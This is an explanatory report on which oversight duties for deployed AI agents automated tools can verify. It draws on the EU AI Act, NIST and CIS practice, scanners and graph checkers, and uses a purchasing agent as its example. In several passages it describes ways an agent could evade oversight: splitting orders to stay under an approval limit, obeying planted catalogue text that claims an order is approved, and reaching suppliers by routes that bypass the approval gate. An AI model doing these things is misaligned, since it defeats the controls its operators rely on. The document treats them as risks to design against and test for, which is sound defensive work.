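# Which properties of a deployed AI agent can automated tools verify?

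## What must an agent's operator be able to show, and what counts as verifying it?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, together with the software that runs those calls. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers a question, an agent may search a database, fill in a form, send an email and then decide what to do next based on the results. Companies use agents for customer support, programming, reporting and buying. Operators, the people responsible for these agents, increasingly have to show that the agent keeps logs, that a person reviews its work, that it runs in a closed environment and that its permissions are limited.

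An oversight obligation is a duty, set by law, a standard, a contract or company policy, to keep an agent observable, limited or correctable. Most obligations combine several requirements. "Keep the agent's logs for six months" requires that logs exist, that they cover what the agent did, and that nobody deletes them early. A program might easily confirm that nobody deleted the logs early but be unable to confirm that they cover what the agent did. So it makes sense to split an obligation into clauses that can be checked separately, then ask whether an automated tool can verify each clause and what the tool would have to read.

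### The parts of an agent and the records they leave

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) describes an agent as a language model that decides the next step, a set of tools, some long-term memory and, often, checks that the developer has told the agent to apply to itself. Each run produces what the paper calls an execution path, a sequence of model calls and tool calls with their inputs and outputs. The model chooses the path as it goes, so two runs on the same task can differ in their steps and length, from a handful of steps to thousands.

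Oversight of an agent depends as much on its surroundings as on its model. A company's purchasing agent will serve as the example throughout. Employees send it requests, say for forty office chairs, and it reads suppliers' catalogues, compares offers and sends orders. The company has set four rules. The agent may order only from approved vendors. It needs a buyer's approval for any order above 5,000 euros. It must run in a container, a walled-off environment for a program, that can reach only three network hosts: the model vendor's service, the catalogue server and the order service. The company must keep the agent's logs for six months.

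An artifact is a file or record that a tool can read, such as code, configuration, a permission policy, a log or a signed statement. The parts of the purchasing agent leave quite different artifacts.

| Part | In the purchasing agent | What a tool can read |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A language model on the vendor's servers | A name and version; the vendor keeps the model itself |
| Prompt | Standing instructions, the employee's request, catalogue text | The instruction file; the rest only if the log captures it |
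| Tools | One function to search catalogues, one to send orders | Source code, parameter definitions, versions |
| Credentials | A key to the order service | The policy that lists what the key permits |
| Host | The machine and the container on it | Container settings and network rules |
| Log | The trace, or ordered record, of each run | The entries, and the settings for storage and deletion |
| Human reviewer | A buyer who approves large orders | A login, a decision and a time |

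An operator can easily show an agent's tools, credentials and host, because engineers write them down in files before anything runs. The model is harder to show, because the operator may know which model they requested but not which one actually ran. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a standard record for the work of coding agents, with separate, optional fields for the requested model and the one that ran.

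The reviewer leaves the least evidence. The same format requires the name of an accountable owner, but its list of reviewers is optional and holds only logins or email addresses. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues more generally that the usual logs hold inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors, whereas many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and in how people exercise oversight. The purchasing agent's log would show that a buyer clicked "approve" at 16:58, but not whether the buyer had opened the order.

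Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, would have the agent's software sign the finished record, so that any later edit makes the signature fail. They are careful about how far this goes. A valid signature shows that a particular signer produced this exact content. The content may still be false or leave out something relevant, and a signature does not stop anyone from deleting the whole record. (Their paper sets out a design and reports no experience of using it.)

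### Where the duties come from

The most detailed legal source is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which has no separate category for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of an AI system and of a general-purpose model cover them, but the requirements on logging and human oversight bind an agent only if it counts as a high-risk system. An agent counts as high-risk if it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates (Annex I of the Act), as with AI in robot-assisted surgery, or if its intended purpose falls in one of the eight areas of Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice.

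The European Commission's *Article 12* text, on record-keeping, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. The logs must capture events relevant to spotting risks, to monitoring after the sale and to monitoring in use. The text sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified a match, so those responsible for other high-risk systems have to work out which events are relevant.

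Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides differently. The European Commission's *Article 26* text sets the same requirement for deployers. Both requirements cover only logs under the party's own control, which matters for agents because a model vendor may hold part of the record on its own servers.

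Responsibility for human oversight is also split between the provider and the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, interpret that output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and halt the system through a stop button or something similar. Article 26 then requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to monitor the system's operation. These requirements cover both system features, such as a stop button, and the overseers' state of mind, and some of the legal wording is too loose for any program to evaluate.

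Under the definitions that accompany artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Putting into service includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a company that builds an agent for itself is probably both a provider and a deployer. According to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, Article 16 requires providers to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

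These requirements almost certainly don't bind the purchasing agent while it buys chairs and laptops, because purchasing is not one of the eight areas. The buyer's approval doesn't change this, since human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026. The agent could become high-risk if the company started using it to choose among freelance workers, because the employment area includes access to self-employment. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

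The dates for high-risk duties changed recently, and much writing on the subject still gives the old ones. The duties were due to take effect in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for Annex I systems, as Raposo (2026) recounts in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 8 July, replaced those dates. Under its Article 1(40), Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. Those sections include Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 on logging and human oversight, whose wording did not change.

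A high-risk system already in service before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Operators of agents often replace models and prompts, so many of them will have to decide whether a new model is a significant change in design.

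Outside the EU, the comparable texts are mostly guidance. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced a framework for agents in January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* lists limits on an agent's autonomy and on its access to tools and data, checkpoints at which a human must approve, baseline testing, and access only to whitelisted services. A summary in the legal publication Mondaq adds regular audits, real-time monitoring and logging. These measures are very close to the purchasing agent's four rules, and the framework applies to agents whether or not they are classed as high-risk. In the United States, the standards institute NIST is at an earlier stage. The law firm Pillsbury reported that NIST asked for comments by 9 March 2026 on topics including human supervision, access controls and logging for agents. The request creates no duty,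 but it gives some idea of what later standards may contain.

For most operators, then, the pressing obligations probably come from contracts and their own policies. Companies set spending limits like the purchasing agent's for human staff long before they had agents. The six months match the Act's minimum, which a company might well adopt even if the law didn't require it.

### Enforcing, checking, testing and proving

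When a vendor or an operator calls a rule "verified", they may mean any of four activities, which give different kinds of assurance. The 5,000-euro rule is simple enough to show the differences.

Enforcing a rule means stopping a violation when it is about to happen. The purchasing agent has an approval gate, which is code that holds an action until an authorised person approves it. When the model calls the order function, the gate adds up the lines of the order. If the total exceeds 5,000 euros, the gate holds the order until a buyer has approved that specific order. An instruction in the prompt to "ask a buyer before spending more than 5,000 euros" does not enforce the rule. Kaptein and colleagues point out that prompting makes a bad path less likely, but that no mechanism prevents the action if the model goes ahead anyway. Taking away the agent's key to the order service would enforce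 the rule, but the agent could then buy nothing.

Enforcement alone gives an outsider no evidence that it is happening. Until somebody examines the code or the records, an outsider cannot tell a company with a working gate from one that only believes it has one.

A program checks the record afterwards. For every order above 5,000 euros in the log, it looks for an approval with a buyer's login and a timestamp earlier than the order's. Policy-as-code, meaning rules written in a formal language that a program evaluates, suits this kind of check. Kainan and Hershman describe such checks as comparisons between fields that already exist. The program evaluates only the data it receives, so it cannot supply a field that nobody recorded.

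The result is exact for the orders in the log. But if the agent placed an order in a way that the log does not cover, the check will miss it, so a careful auditor would also compare the log with the invoices that the accounts department paid. A clean result for September is also weak evidence about October, particularly if someone changed the prompt in between.

Testing behaviour means running the agent to see what it does. The company could build a copy of the whole setup with a dummy order service and send it several hundred requests, many for goods costing slightly more than 5,000 euros. Some of the catalogues could contain planted text claiming that the item is already approved. The tester then counts how often the agent tries to order without asking, which is information that no file contains. The result is a rate that holds for that model, that prompt and requests of that kind. A single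 good run is weak evidence because the same agent can take a different path each time.

Switching the gate off also changes what the test measures, from the behaviour of the whole system to the model's own tendency to respect the limit. A tester who leaves the gate on and looks only at completed orders could miss a model that tries to get round the limit every day.

Proving a statement about all cases is the most ambitious of the four, and it works on a narrower object. For the gate, the statement might be:

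*for every order r that the gate forwards: total(r) ≤ 5,000 or approved(r)*

A proof covers every possible order, including ones a tester might not think of, such as an order with a negative quantity on one line that lowers the total. If *total* is just the sum of the lines, that order satisfies the statement, which is a reason to define *total* with care. Kaptein and colleagues argue that verifying an agent's behaviour at design time is impossible, because "there is no single behavior to verify". That seems right about the model, but this proof is only about the gate, which may be no more than fifty lines of code. The proof holds for any input the model sends, so it needs no assumption about how the model behaves.

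The proof applies only to orders that pass through the gate, so the company must separately establish complete mediation, meaning that every order goes through the check. The proof also takes *approved(r)* as given, so the statement is still true if buyers approve everything without looking.

Suppose an employee asks for 12,000 euros' worth of laptops and the agent sends three orders of 4,000 euros each. The gate lets all three through, the log check finds nothing wrong, and the proof remains valid. The test would reveal the problem only if the tester had thought to count split orders as failures. All of these tools worked as specified, but the company wrote a rule about orders when it perhaps meant a rule about purchases. A person has to decide which it meant and write that into the specification, the exact statement of what is to be verified. The repair is then fairly easy, because both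 the gate and the log check can add up a week's orders to the same vendor. Kaptein and colleagues regard this as normal for agents, in that the violations organisations care about are often properties of a sequence of actions, each harmless by itself.

Clauses fall into three groups, depending on what it takes to settle them. A clause is artifact-checkable if a tool can settle it by reading files or run-time records, for example by checking whether the log store still holds entries from six months ago. A clause is test-dependent if it concerns what the agent would do, such as whether the purchasing agent would split an order to stay under the limit. Running the agent is the only way to answer such a question, and it gives only an estimate. A clause is judgement-dependent if no available artifact or test settles it and a person has to decide. The buyer's "necessary competence" probably belongs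 in this group.

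## How can an obligation be assigned to one of the three groups?

An obligation usually spans several groups, so each of its clauses is assigned separately. The purchasing agent's rule on large orders requires that a buyer approve the order, do so before it goes out, and know what they are approving. A tool can use timestamps to check whether the approval came first, but not what the buyer knew.

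Security auditors already split requirements in this way. NIST publishes a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and a companion, SP 800-53A, with procedures for assessing each control. The fifth revision of the companion (NIST, 2022) divides controls into determination statements, and an assessor marks each one as satisfied or "other than satisfied". *Testable Controls and Security Capabilities for Continuous Monitoring* (Takamura and Licata, 2025) gives the example of a control item that requires an organisation to monitor and review changes to a system's configuration. SP 800-53A has one statement for the monitoring and another for the reviewing. Automation may work for one statement and not for another, so Takamura and Licata expect somebody to look at each statement separately. In this example, software can monitor the changes by itself, but a person has to review them.

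### Questions to ask of each clause

The first question is whether an observable fact would settle the clause. Anyone with access can look up whether "the log store still holds entries from June." A clause such as "the buyer understood the order" can't be checked that way, so it can go straight to the last question below.

If there is such a fact, the next question is whether the criterion is exact, meaning that two people with the same records would always reach the same answer. "Above 5,000 euros" becomes exact only once the company adds a line saying whether delivery charges count, because an order for 4,900 euros of chairs with 200 euros of delivery is above the limit only if they do. "The necessary competence", which the AI Act requires of human overseers, is harder to make exact. The company could substitute an exact criterion, such as every buyer having completed a two-hour course,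 and a tool could then check the training records. The tool would verify only attendance, so somebody would still have to judge whether attendance is good enough evidence of competence, and people easily forget this once the check has passed.

The next question is whether the agent can write to the record. If the log entry "approved by buyer" exists because the model called a logging tool, it records only what the model reported, and the model may have misread an email or followed text that somebody planted in a catalogue. A record that the order service or the gate writes is much better evidence, if the agent's key does not allow it to edit that record. If the agent's own entries are the only evidence, the clause is not yet artifact-checkable. This is often easy to fix, because the software that runs the tool calls can write the entry instead of the model.

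If records don't settle the clause, the last step is to classify it by the reason they don't. The clause may concern inputs that nobody has seen yet, such as next month's requests and catalogues. It is then test-dependent if the model's choice decides the outcome. If ordinary code decides the outcome, the clause is artifact-checkable even though the inputs are unseen, because a tool can read the code or prove something about it. If the clause instead concerns a state that no one can observe, such as the buyer's attention, it is judgement-dependent.

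A few clauses don't fit this order. For example, whether the agent writes courteously to suppliers depends on unseen inputs, and "courteously" is not an exact criterion. The company would have to run the agent and ask people to grade the emails. It seems best to call such a clause test-dependent and to note that people do the scoring.

### Koch and Wellbrock's placement test

A published procedure covers much of the same ground. Koch and Wellbrock (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, reviewed 24 sources on how to evaluate, govern and control agents. They concluded that governance frameworks define what an agent should be allowed to do, but don't identify the point at which a system could block a particular action or how anyone could later prove compliance. To close that gap they propose a test, called ODTA after its four questions, for deciding where a requirement belongs:

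- Observability: can the system observe the event before the action or at the moment it happens?
- Decidability: is the rule crisp enough to automate without unacceptable ambiguity?
- Timeliness: can an intervention come early enough to reduce the risk without defeating the task?
- Attestability: if enforcement is imperfect, can people still reconstruct the evidence from logs, traces, signatures or attestations?

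Each answer is 1 or 0, depending on whether the requirement *r* has the property strongly enough for the deployment in question. Two formulas then give the placement:

*runtime candidate(r) ⇐ O(r) ∧ D(r) ∧ T(r)*

*assurance-first(r) ⇐ A(r) ∧ ¬(O(r) ∧ D(r) ∧ T(r))*

A requirement is a candidate for enforcement during the run if it is observable, decidable and timely. If it lacks at least one of those properties but is attestable, the company should rely first on checking the evidence afterwards. Because the first formula doesn't include attestability, a requirement can be a good candidate for enforcement even if the company could never show an outsider that it had enforced it.

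Koch and Wellbrock describe four classes of requirement. These map only roughly onto the three groups, because ODTA is about where to place a control and the groups are about how to verify a claim.

| Class | When it applies | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime-enforceable | The system can block, rewrite or hold the action before it takes effect | Artifact-checkable, once the check exists in code |
| Post hoc auditable | Prevention is weak or partial, but people can reconstruct whether the rule held | Artifact-checkable, if the criterion is exact |
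| Human-judgment dependent | The rule's meaning is contested, value-laden or too dependent on context | Judgement-dependent |
| Design-time only | Nobody can observe or reconstruct the key facts of the run, so control depends on architecture, process or choice of vendor | Artifact-checkable where a file records the design choice; otherwise mostly judgement-dependent |

None of the ODTA classes corresponds to the test-dependent group. Koch and Wellbrock treat evaluation, which measures what an agent achieves and how it fails, as a separate layer of their framework, so a claim such as "the model rarely tries to get round the limit" doesn't fit naturally in the table. Someone who sorted an agent's obligations with ODTA alone could overlook the need for behavioural tests.

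The formulas also fail to distinguish an auditable rule from a contested one. Suppose a company requires its supplier rankings to be fair and keeps full records of them. Decidability is 0 and attestability is 1, which means an audit under the second formula. But a person would still have to decide what "fair" means. Koch and Wellbrock address this in prose, saying that low decidability typically signals dependence on human judgement.

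They apply the test to a procurement agent much like the purchasing agent. It queries approved vendors, compares quotes, checks the budget, pauses for a human's approval above a threshold, then issues the order. They classify the rule that only approved vendors may receive orders as runtime-enforceable, with medium attestability. The approval rule is runtime-enforceable "plus assurance", because someone must later be able to find the approval, the approver's identity and the time. The limit on which systems the agent may access falls partly under design, through narrow credentials, and partly under runtime, through logs of denied actions. Fair ranking of suppliers needs human judgement and an audit afterwards. The requirement that people can attribute and replay every consequential action is auditable afterwards, but only if the software records the right details when each action happens.

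Only the vendor rule belongs to a single group. The others span more than one because they are whole requirements, and splitting them into clauses would remove much of this mixing. For example, "the agent's credentials cover only procurement systems" is a claim about a permission policy, and "the system refused every attempt to go further" is a claim about a log.

Koch and Wellbrock ran no experiments, and they acknowledge that placement may vary with the domain, risk tolerance and system architecture. They think the test makes placement less arbitrary but still leaves some arbitrariness. They leave the question of whether different people applying the test would agree to future work. Disagreement seems most likely over decidability, because "crisp enough" is a vague criterion. A company could get some idea of how much people disagree by asking two people to sort the same clauses separately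 and comparing the results.

### Older ways of sorting checks

SP 800-53A sorts assessment methods by what the assessor does. *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) derives its procedures from SP 800-53A and defines the three methods. Examining means reviewing or analysing things such as policies, settings and audit records. Interviewing means holding discussions with people. Testing means exercising a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour. To check whether a company restricts its privileged accounts, an assessor might examine the list of accounts, interview the administrators and test the mechanism that enforces the restriction. Since all three methods can apply to one requirement, you can't tell from the method which group a clause belongs to.

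The word "test" can mislead here. NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) classifies automated assessments as tests because they compare a desired state or behaviour with the actual one. A script that compares the container's network rules with the three permitted hosts therefore counts as a test, although the clause is artifact-checkable and nobody has run the agent. An operator could truthfully report that every control had passed a NIST-style test without knowing anything about how the model behaves.

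Takamura and Licata's conditions for automating a check are more useful for agents. The actual and desired states must both exist as machine-readable data, in forms that a program can readily compare. Someone must also have defined how to compute a violation, what threshold applies and how to report the result to people. The desired state is probably what companies most often lack. If the list of permitted hosts exists only in an engineer's memory, a tool can print the container's network rules but can't check whether they are right. Takamura and Licata would let automated checks replace manual ones once the automated checks are at least as complete and timely.

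The Center for Internet Security (CIS) publishes Benchmarks, which are sets of recommended secure settings for software, and labels each recommendation "automated" or "manual". CIS (2021) defines a recommendation as manual if no automated method can assess it, if it requires local site knowledge, or if it requires review by a person. A company can supply local knowledge, such as which vendors it has approved, by writing it in a file, but a recommendation that requires a person's review may always require it.

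CIS adopted these labels because members had wrongly taken the earlier label "not scored" to mean "less important". The new labels may not have fixed this, since CIS leaves manual results out of the pass percentage in its assessment reports, so a system can score 100% while every manual item remains unchecked. An operator who reported only the share of artifact-checkable clauses that an agent had passed would give the same false assurance. The labels also describe what a tool could assess, which may be more than any given tool does assess. Some recommendations are labeled "automated" before CIS has written an automated check for them, and CIS's *Why are "automated" and "manual" listed in a benchmark* (2021) explains that the labels are also meant for other vendors' tools.

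*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) probably has the most detailed scheme of this kind for AI law. It breaks the Act's duties for high-risk systems into 11 requirements, 48 sub-requirements and 66 verification activities. Each activity is either a control (a process-based safeguard such as documentation or quality management) or a test (an empirical evaluation of how the system behaves or performs).

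They list all seven of their checks on human oversight as controls, but some of them pose very different problems for a tool. One check ensures that tamper-evident logs record the system's actions, and a tool can detect tampering from the log itself. Another confirms that an operator can take over the system at any time, which someone has to test by attempting a takeover while the system is running. A third assesses whether operators are able to supervise the system, which is largely a matter of judgement.

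Elsewhere in the scheme, encryption counts as a test and logging as a control, although a tool could verify much of either from configuration files. This is consistent with the scheme's purpose, because Buscemi and colleagues wanted a common structure for organising evidence and expect others to divide the duties differently. But an operator who takes "control" to mean that paperwork is enough might never try the stop button. Their case study, a system for detecting cyberattacks on vehicles at the manufacturer Scania, gives some reason for concern. The check on manual override covers taking control at any time during operation, but the Scania entry records that engineers and operators can override the detector's decisions and reclassify labels "during development".

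### How the agent's design changes the group

Sorting obligations is harder than these schemes suggest, because the group depends on how the company built the agent as well as on the wording of the clause. For example, the clause "Orders above 5,000 euros need a buyer's approval" can be test-dependent in one design and artifact-checkable in another.

If the rule is only in the prompt, a tool can confirm that the instruction file contains it, but not that next month's large orders will wait for a buyer's approval. That depends on the model, the catalogue text and how employees phrase their requests, so the clause about future orders is test-dependent. If the company sent the agent 400 large requests and it asked for approval 398 times, the company would have a fair estimate for requests of that kind but no guarantee about the next one. Past orders are a partial exception, because anyone can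 compare September's orders with September's approvals under either design, but in a prompt-only system the only record of an approval may be a line that the agent wrote.

Now suppose that an approval gate holds every large order. The obligation's wording is unchanged, but code now decides whether it is met. A tool can read that code, check in the permission policy that only the gate can use the key to the order service, and compare the gate's records with the orders. The obligation is therefore artifact-checkable for both past and future orders. Test runs would still be useful for learning about the model, but they are no longer needed to verify this obligation.

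Koch and Wellbrock predict, as a proposition for later studies to test, that observable, decidable and timely requirements will benefit more from checks during the run than from prompt instructions alone. The point about verification holds even if the prediction fails. A model that obeyed its prompt every time would be as safe as the gate on this rule, but no tool could establish by reading the files that the model would always obey.

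A clause can also become test-dependent again. The company might later give the agent a web browser to look up delivery times on vendors' sites, and open the container's network rules to allow this. The agent may then be able to buy through a vendor's web shop without passing the gate. Even though the gate's code hasn't changed, the clause is test-dependent until the company closes the new route. A list of sorted clauses is valid for one version of the design, and the operator needs to review it whenever the tools, keys or network rules change.

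Operators can use this dependence deliberately by moving rules from the prompt into code, which is often worthwhile but has drawbacks. Koch and Wellbrock describe a coarse policy that blocks every vendor outside the catalogue, including a legitimate emergency purchase that should have followed an exception path. They consider requirements with low decidability or timeliness often "misplaced" at run time, so failing to enforce them there is no reason for a stricter gate. A company that forced "choose suppliers fairly" into code would need an exact rule, perhaps the lowest price, and might make worse choices. Some clauses can't be made easier to check this way. If a gate opens the full order on the buyer's screen, a tool can check that the order was displayed, but the buyer's attention is as hard to observe as before.

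### Two clauses sorted

Consider first a clause from the rule on vendors: *every order goes to a vendor that is on the approved list at the moment of sending.*

Compliance with the clause depends on an observable fact, whether the vendor on the order appears in the list in force at that moment. The criterion is exact if the company matches vendors by number rather than name, since two firms may trade under nearly the same name. The order service records the vendor, and the purchasing department maintains the list. The agent's key lets it submit orders and read the list, but not edit the list or past orders. Future orders are unseen inputs, but the gate uses ordinary code to compare each one with the list. The clause is therefore artifact-checkable. All four of its ODTA values are 1, so it is a candidate for enforcement during the run.

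The tool would have to read the gate's code, the order records and every dated version of the list. The dates matter because a tool that compared old orders with today's list would flag a valid order to a vendor the company removed last week, and miss an invalid order to a vendor the company added later. Koch and Wellbrock describe a similar failure, in which an agent retrieves a stale vendor record and sends a valid-looking order to an unapproved supplier. The company has an approved list, but nothing checks the order against it at the point of sending. Whether the vendors deserve their place on the list is a separate clause, which the purchasing department would have to judge.

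The second clause comes from the rule on approvals: *the agent does not split a purchase to keep each order under 5,000 euros.*

The orders are observable, but the criterion is not exact. Two orders of 3,000 euros to one vendor on the same day may be one purchase of desks split into two orders, or separate purchases of desks for one office and lamps for another. The company could define a split as two or more orders to the same vendor within seven days, from the same employee's request, that together exceed 5,000 euros. The tool then needs a record of which request each order came from. The software that runs the tool calls should attach the request number, because if the model did, the agent would be supplying the evidence used to check it. A tool can then determine whether the agent split any purchases in September. The clause also covers what the model would do with requests that nobody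 has sent yet, so it is test-dependent as long as no code prevents a split.

ODTA gives a different answer. Without the definition, decidability is 0 and attestability is 1, so the second formula places the clause under assurance. The company would then audit past orders, which is sensible, but it would still need test runs for future ones.

If the company builds the weekly total into the gate, splits that meet the definition become artifact-checkable. The model could still divide a purchase between two vendors, or send the second order on the eighth day. The company would have to decide whether those count as splits before anyone could write tests for them.

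## What can a tool learn from the repository alone?

An agent's repository contains the files engineers use to build and deploy it. A tool can scan these files before the agent first runs and again after every change, so this is usually the easiest evidence for an operator to get. In the purchasing agent's repository, a scanner would find the following.

| File | Contents | What a scanner can check |
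|---|---|---|
| Source code | The approval gate and the tool functions | Whether the order function calls the gate |
| Lock file | The exact version of every software library in use | Whether any of those versions has a published vulnerability |
| Tool definitions | Each tool's name and parameters | Whether the agent has a tool that nobody approved |
| Prompt | The standing instructions | Whether the 5,000-euro rule is in them |
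| Container and deployment files | Permitted hosts, file access, user account | Whether the list of hosts has only the three permitted ones |
| Build settings | The steps that run before each release | Whether a failed test stops the release |

All of these files describe the agent that the engineers meant to deploy, which may differ from the one now running.

A scanner can also compare the files with each other. *Agents as Software* (2026), a research agenda, proposes checking that every argument a tool needs comes from something the agent has access to, such as the user's request or an earlier result. If the purchasing agent's order tool requires a vendor number and none of its other tools returns one, the model will have to guess. A scanner can find this problem without running the agent.

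### How scanners work

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner for agents written in Python that combines three common techniques. The simplest is pattern matching. To find passwords and access keys left in a file, the scanner looks for text that looks like a key, then measures how random the text is, because a placeholder such as "your-key-here" is less random than a real key.

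Data-flow analysis follows a value through the code. The scanner marks the places where untrusted text enters, such as a tool's parameters or the model's reply, and traces where the program passes it. If the text can reach a dangerous operation, such as a database query or a system command, the scanner reports the route. It gives the finding a lower confidence rating if the text goes through a cleaning function first. In the purchasing agent, this could reveal that a supplier's product description ends up inside a database query.

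Configuration rules suit files with named fields. The scanner parses the settings that connect an agent to its tools and compares them with fixed limits. It flags, for example, access to the whole file system or a missing sandbox.

Zhang and colleagues tested the scanner on 22 samples containing 42 known flaws. It found 40 of them and raised 6 false alarms. Two general-purpose scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 flaws respectively, with no false alarms. The team built both the scanner and the benchmark, so the scanner would probably do worse on unfamiliar code. It also follows data only within a single function, so it can't trace the product description if the purchasing agent's search tool passes it to a helper function that runs the query.

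With a language model, a tool can also read ordinary prose, such as a written policy. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that extracts rules from a policy and uses ordinary code to check them against the tool definitions. In a retail example, the policy required the agent to authenticate the user at the start of the conversation. The extracted rule blocked every tool until the user had authenticated, including the two authentication tools, so no conversation could have got past the first step. The check found the deadlock and exempted those two tools. This division of labour seems sensible, since extracting the rules requires interpretation and code can check for a deadlock exactly.

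A clean result covers only the properties the scanner checks. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reviews analysers for workflow structure, sandbox use, privacy leaks and other properties, and reports that none specifically checked whether an agent could repeat a costly action without limit. A purchasing agent that reorders the same chairs whenever a confirmation email fails to arrive could pass all of these analysers.

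### From presence to effect

A scanner can quickly find a function called *request_approval* in the purchasing agent's code. The function's effect depends on the rest of the program, because the order tool might have a second route that bypasses it. Checking for such a route is a reachability question, which asks whether execution can get from the start of the program to the order tool without going through the approval.

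Xavier, Jolly and colleagues (2026), in *Agentproof*, built a tool that treats the two questions as separate checks. It works on agents whose developers have laid out the steps as a graph, in which each node is a step (a model call, a tool call, a human approval) and each edge is a permitted move to another step. With *V* as the set of nodes, the check for presence is:

*HumanGate(G) ⇔ there is a node v in V with kind(v) = HUMAN*

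The stronger check takes a set *S* of sensitive tools and requires every path from the start to a tool in *S* to pass through a human node. The checker deletes all the human nodes from the graph and searches from the start. If it can still reach a sensitive tool, it prints the route that bypasses human nodes.

Suppose the company adds a "repeat last order" button for employees, and an engineer connects it directly to the step that sends orders. The presence check still passes, because the buyer's approval is still in the graph. The stronger check fails and prints the path: start, repeat order, send order.

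It would also flag the ordinary route for orders below 5,000 euros, because the graph contains no amounts to show that this route rightly skips the buyer. A better requirement for this agent is complete mediation, which means that every path passes through the gate. If the graph includes every route, complete mediation and a proof of the gate's code together cover most of what the company wants to show.

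That condition can fail in several ways. A step's own code might contact the order service directly, and the graph would not show it. In LangGraph, one of the four frameworks Agentproof supports, the tool identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name. It would mistake a real human approval step called "buyer_signoff" for a model call, and would presumably accept a step called "human_review" that approves everything automatically.

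### What Rice's theorem rules out

No scanner can answer the reachability question correctly for every program. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. The theorem covers properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property.

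The proof rests on the halting problem: no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it ever finishes. Suppose a scanner could always determine whether a program will send an order without approval. For any program *P* that has no access to the order service, we could write a new program that runs *P* and then sends an unapproved order. The new program sends that order exactly when *P* finishes, so the scanner could determine whether any such *P* finishes, which is impossible.

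The theorem only rules out a method that works on every program and never answers "don't know". It doesn't stop anyone from proving that a particular fifty-line gate is correct, and it doesn't apply to facts about text, such as whether the prompt contains the figure 5,000. It also isn't the main reason that a language model's choices are hard to verify. A model with fixed weights and a limit on the length of its input and output has a finite number of possible inputs, so somebody could in principle try them all, but there are far too many to do so in practice.

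One way around the theorem is to restrict the program. A workflow graph has finitely many nodes, so a search of it always ends. Agentproof's basic checks take time roughly proportional to the number of nodes and edges. Permission policies often use restricted languages for a similar reason.

The other way is conservative analysis, which deliberately overestimates what the program can do. Agentproof assumes that the agent might take any branch, whatever condition the developers attached to it. If the tool finds no path that avoids the gate, no real run avoids it either, provided the graph is accurate. If it does find a path, the program may never take it. For example, an emergency route around the gate would fail the check even if it depends on a setting nobody turns on. That would be a false alarm about the agent's present behaviour, though a careful auditor might want the route removed anyway.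 Xavier and colleagues did not measure how often such false alarms occur.

Many practical scanners make the opposite error: they can miss real flaws. Agent Audit's analysis stops at the edge of each function, so a clean result does not rule out flaws along the paths it did not follow. An operator who reports a clean scan should therefore specify which kind of tool produced it.

### Safeguards in 157 agent projects

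*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the safeguards in 157 public agent projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each project had at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) in May 2026, used a language model and let the model act, for example by running commands or editing files. The team used automated search and language models to find candidate files, which people then checked by hand. They recorded the routes by which each agent could act and the safeguards on those routes. Every label had to be based on something visible in the repository.

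The table pairs each kind of access with the safeguard that most directly limits it. Each percentage is a share of the projects with that kind of access, not of all 157 projects.

| What the agent can reach | Projects | Direct safeguard | Projects without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passwords and keys | 155 | Secret management and redaction | 56 (36.1%) |
| Networks and outside services | 156 | Permission and policy controls | 54 (34.6%) |
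| Commands on the host machine | 148 | Sandboxing or isolation | 45 (30.4%) |
| Files | 153 | Sandboxing or isolation | 46 (30.1%) |
| Plugins and external tool servers | 144 | An explicit register of them | 39 (27.1%) |
| Browser sessions | 119 | Limits on sites and session data | 32 (26.9%) |

Approval was more common than sandboxing. Of the 148 projects whose agents could run commands, 137 had some form of approval or authorisation. But 152 of the 157 projects offered several routes to similar powers, and a control on one route may not cover the others. In 123 projects, the team saw a possible way for an action that needs approval in interactive use to go ahead without it in another mode, such as an automatic one. The team presents these as cases to review and did not confirm that they were vulnerabilities.

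Far more projects had safeguards than had tests for them. Ordinary software tests appeared in 137 projects, but only 8 had tests of whether planted or hostile text could redirect the agent.

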